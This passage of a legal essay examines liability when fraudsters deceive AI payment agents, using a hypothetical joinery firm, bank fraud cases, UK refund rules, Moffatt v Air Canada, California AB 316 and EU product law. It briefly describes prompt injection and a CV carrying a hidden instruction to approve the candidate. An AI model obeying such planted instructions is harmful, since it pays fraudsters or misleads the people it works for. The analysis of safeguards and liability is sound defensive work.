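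The firm would have a better case if the agent had broken a limit that the bank knew about. For example, if the firm had told the bank in writing not to pay any new account until the owner had confirmed it by telephone, the agent would have had no authority to make the payment alone. A bank that ignored that instruction could not rely on its security procedure. The firm's case is much weaker if the limit exists only in the agent's own instructions.

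Dual control may be less effective when software does the approving. Wollman assumed that two employees of one company would rarely fall for the same scam, which is a poor assumption about two copies of one agent. If the joinery firm gave both logins to such copies, it would follow the bank's procedure but might lose most of the protection.

### Refunds for deceived payers in Britain

British courts have also been reluctant to make banks reimburse fraud victims who sent the money themselves. Fiona Philipp sued Barclays after fraudsters tricked her into transferring £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays won in the Supreme Court in 2023, Tobin and Ridley reported for Reuters. The court held that a bank must ordinarily carry out a clear instruction that its customer has authorised, even if a fraudster deceived the customer into giving it.

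Suing other firms that handled the money is expensive. CMS's *Moorwand Ltd v Hamblin Ors* notes that the parties in a later payment fraud case spent around £1 million on a dispute over just under £160,000.

Since 7 October 2024, rules from the Payment Systems Regulator and the Bank of England have required banks to refund customers whom a fraudster deceived into making a payment between British accounts, so many victims no longer have to sue. The bank must refund up to £85,000 per claim and may deduct an excess of up to £100. The bank that received the money pays half the cost, which gives it a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers. The rules cover individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. They would not have helped Philipp, because the money went abroad.

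A bank can refuse a refund if it proves that the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning from the bank. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough, so the customer's gullibility usually makes no difference to the refund. The bank also can't refuse a refund for gross negligence if the customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves from the scam.

If the joinery firm is small enough, it could recover its £40,000, less any excess, and each bank would pay about £20,000. If the invoice were for £120,000, the cap would leave the firm £35,000 short. A firm with 50 employees would get nothing under these rules, although it might find a fraud of the same size just as hard to detect.

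It is unclear whether the duty applies when the fraudster deceives only software. The rules describe a customer whom someone has manipulated into paying, and nobody at the joinery firm had read the invoice. The firm could reply that a company always acts through something or someone, and that it shouldn't lose its refund for using an agent instead of a clerk. The exception for gross negligence is similarly unclear. If the bank's website shows the agent a fraud warning and the agent continues, a court or ombudsman would have to decide whether the bank had warned the firm. It would be safest for both sides if the bank sent such warnings to a person.

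### Making the telephone company check

American law on pretexting at first dealt mainly with the person who lied. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 made it illegal to obtain a bank customer's information under false pretences. Congress passed the Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act after the scandal over Hewlett-Packard's investigators. That act, in force since January 2007, allows up to ten years in prison for obtaining telephone records by deception.

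These laws work against investigators who have an address and a client, but they are much less useful against an unknown fraudster abroad, and they do not return anyone's money. Sending the false invoice was already fraud, and another ban would not help the joinery firm recover its £40,000.

In 2007 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, also imposed duties on the companies that pretexters deceive. Someone who phones for a record of calls must now give a password, and the company may not verify the caller's identity just by asking for personal details that an impostor could find out. If the caller doesn't give the password, the company can only send the record to the customer's address on file or call back on the number on file. It must also tell customers when someone changes their password or address.

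The Commission went further and announced that if a pretexter obtained a customer's records, it would infer that the company had not protected them properly. The company could rebut this by showing that its precautions were reasonable. The rule puts the burden on the organisation that designs the check, whether or not a particular clerk was careless, and would apply equally if an AI agent replaced the clerk.

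No equivalent rule covers the joinery firm, but the method would work well for invoices. The firm's software could block payments to a supplier's new account until someone had called the number already on file. If a regulator also copied the Commission's inference, then after a false payment the firm would have to show that it had used such a check, and saying that the invoice looked genuine would not be enough.

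### A company answers for its chatbot

No court appears to have ruled yet on who bears the loss when an outsider manipulates an AI agent. Clorox's pending suit against Cognizant concerns human help-desk workers. The best-known decision about a company's responsibility for its software involved a chatbot that gave wrong information without anyone deceiving it.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website said it did not give such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

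Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page over another. It awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

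The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning is persuasive. Under that reasoning, the joinery firm could not avoid its debt to the timber merchant by blaming the agent for the mistake over the false invoice. The firm still owes £40,000 for the timber. The answer might be different if the merchant's carelessness had helped the fraudster, for instance by letting someone take over its email account.

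The decision does not similarly protect a fraudster who lies to a refund agent and then demands the money it promised. Moffatt, unlike the fraudster, relied honestly on information from the company's software.

California has put part of this principle into a statute. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault belongs to someone else.

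If the joinery firm sued its agent's provider in California, AB 316 would prevent the provider from defending itself by blaming the agent. The provider could still blame the fraudster, or argue that the firm should not have let an agent pay new accounts without a check. The firm would also need a separate legal ground for its claim, such as breach of contract, because AB 316 creates no new right to compensation.

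### Software as a defective product in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive takes effect through national laws and covers software placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, what other products it would connect to, and whether it met the relevant cybersecurity requirements. This test is broader than asking whether the maker could have chosen a reasonable alternative design, although evidence of a cheap alternative would surely help a claimant. A warning that false messages may deceive the agent would affect what people expect, but according to the Directive's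 introductory text, warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe.

Several of the Directive's other rules favour people whose agents have been deceived. If a defect and an outsider's act together caused the damage, the maker cannot use the outsider's role to reduce what it owes. The introductory text mentions outsiders who exploit a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. The maker has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but this would be difficult to use for prompt injection, which has been known by that name since 2022. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for example by failing to install a security update.

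Yet the Directive would probably not help with the false invoice. Only individuals can claim, so a joinery company could not. An individual whose household agent paid the same invoice might not recover the money either. The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. Its introductory text excludes "pure economic loss", which is lost money without any of those kinds of damage. Money that an agent sends to a fraudster seems to be pure economic loss, although no court has yet ruled on this.

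If an email tricked a household agent into deleting the family's photographs, the family could claim against the provider for the lost data. Rather oddly, if the same email tricked the agent into emptying the family's bank account, they would probably have to rely instead on banking law, their contract with the provider, or national negligence law.

The EU's AI Act regulates products instead of compensating victims, so any fine for a breach doesn't go to whoever lost the money. The Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to make them resist outsiders who try to change what the systems do, including with inputs designed to cause mistakes. The EU has postponed this duty until December 2027. It will cover uses such as sorting job applicants, so it would apply to David C's example of a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Paying a supplier is not on the list of high-risk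 uses, so the joinery firm's agent would probably not be covered even then.

### What is left to the contract

The joinery firm's claim against the provider therefore depends mostly on their contract. Suppose the agent costs £200 a month and the contract limits the provider's liability to six months' fees. Even if the firm proved that the agent was badly designed, it would recover £1,200 and bear the other £38,800 itself, unless a court found the limit unfair.

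A similar clause in Patco's online banking agreement made the bank liable only for gross negligence, and only up to six months of fees. But as Lynch explains, a bank and its customer generally can't use a contract to change the rights that Article 4A gives them, so Patco could still challenge the bank's security. No comparable law written for AI agents protects business customers of AI providers.

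A court or legislature could borrow the test of commercial reasonableness for AI agents. The reason for placing the burden on banks applies quite well to AI providers, which design the safeguards and know more than their customers about how often attacks succeed. The provider would have to offer safeguards that suited the customer's work. For a firm that pays the same 20 suppliers every month, these might include a list of approved accounts and a telephone check before anyone changes it. If the firm refused both in writing because they were inconvenient, it would be in Choice Escrow's position and should bear the loss.

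A provider that offered only an approval box for every invoice would have a weaker defence because of approval fatigue. Its position would be much like that of Patco's bank, which weakened its security questions by asking them for every payment.
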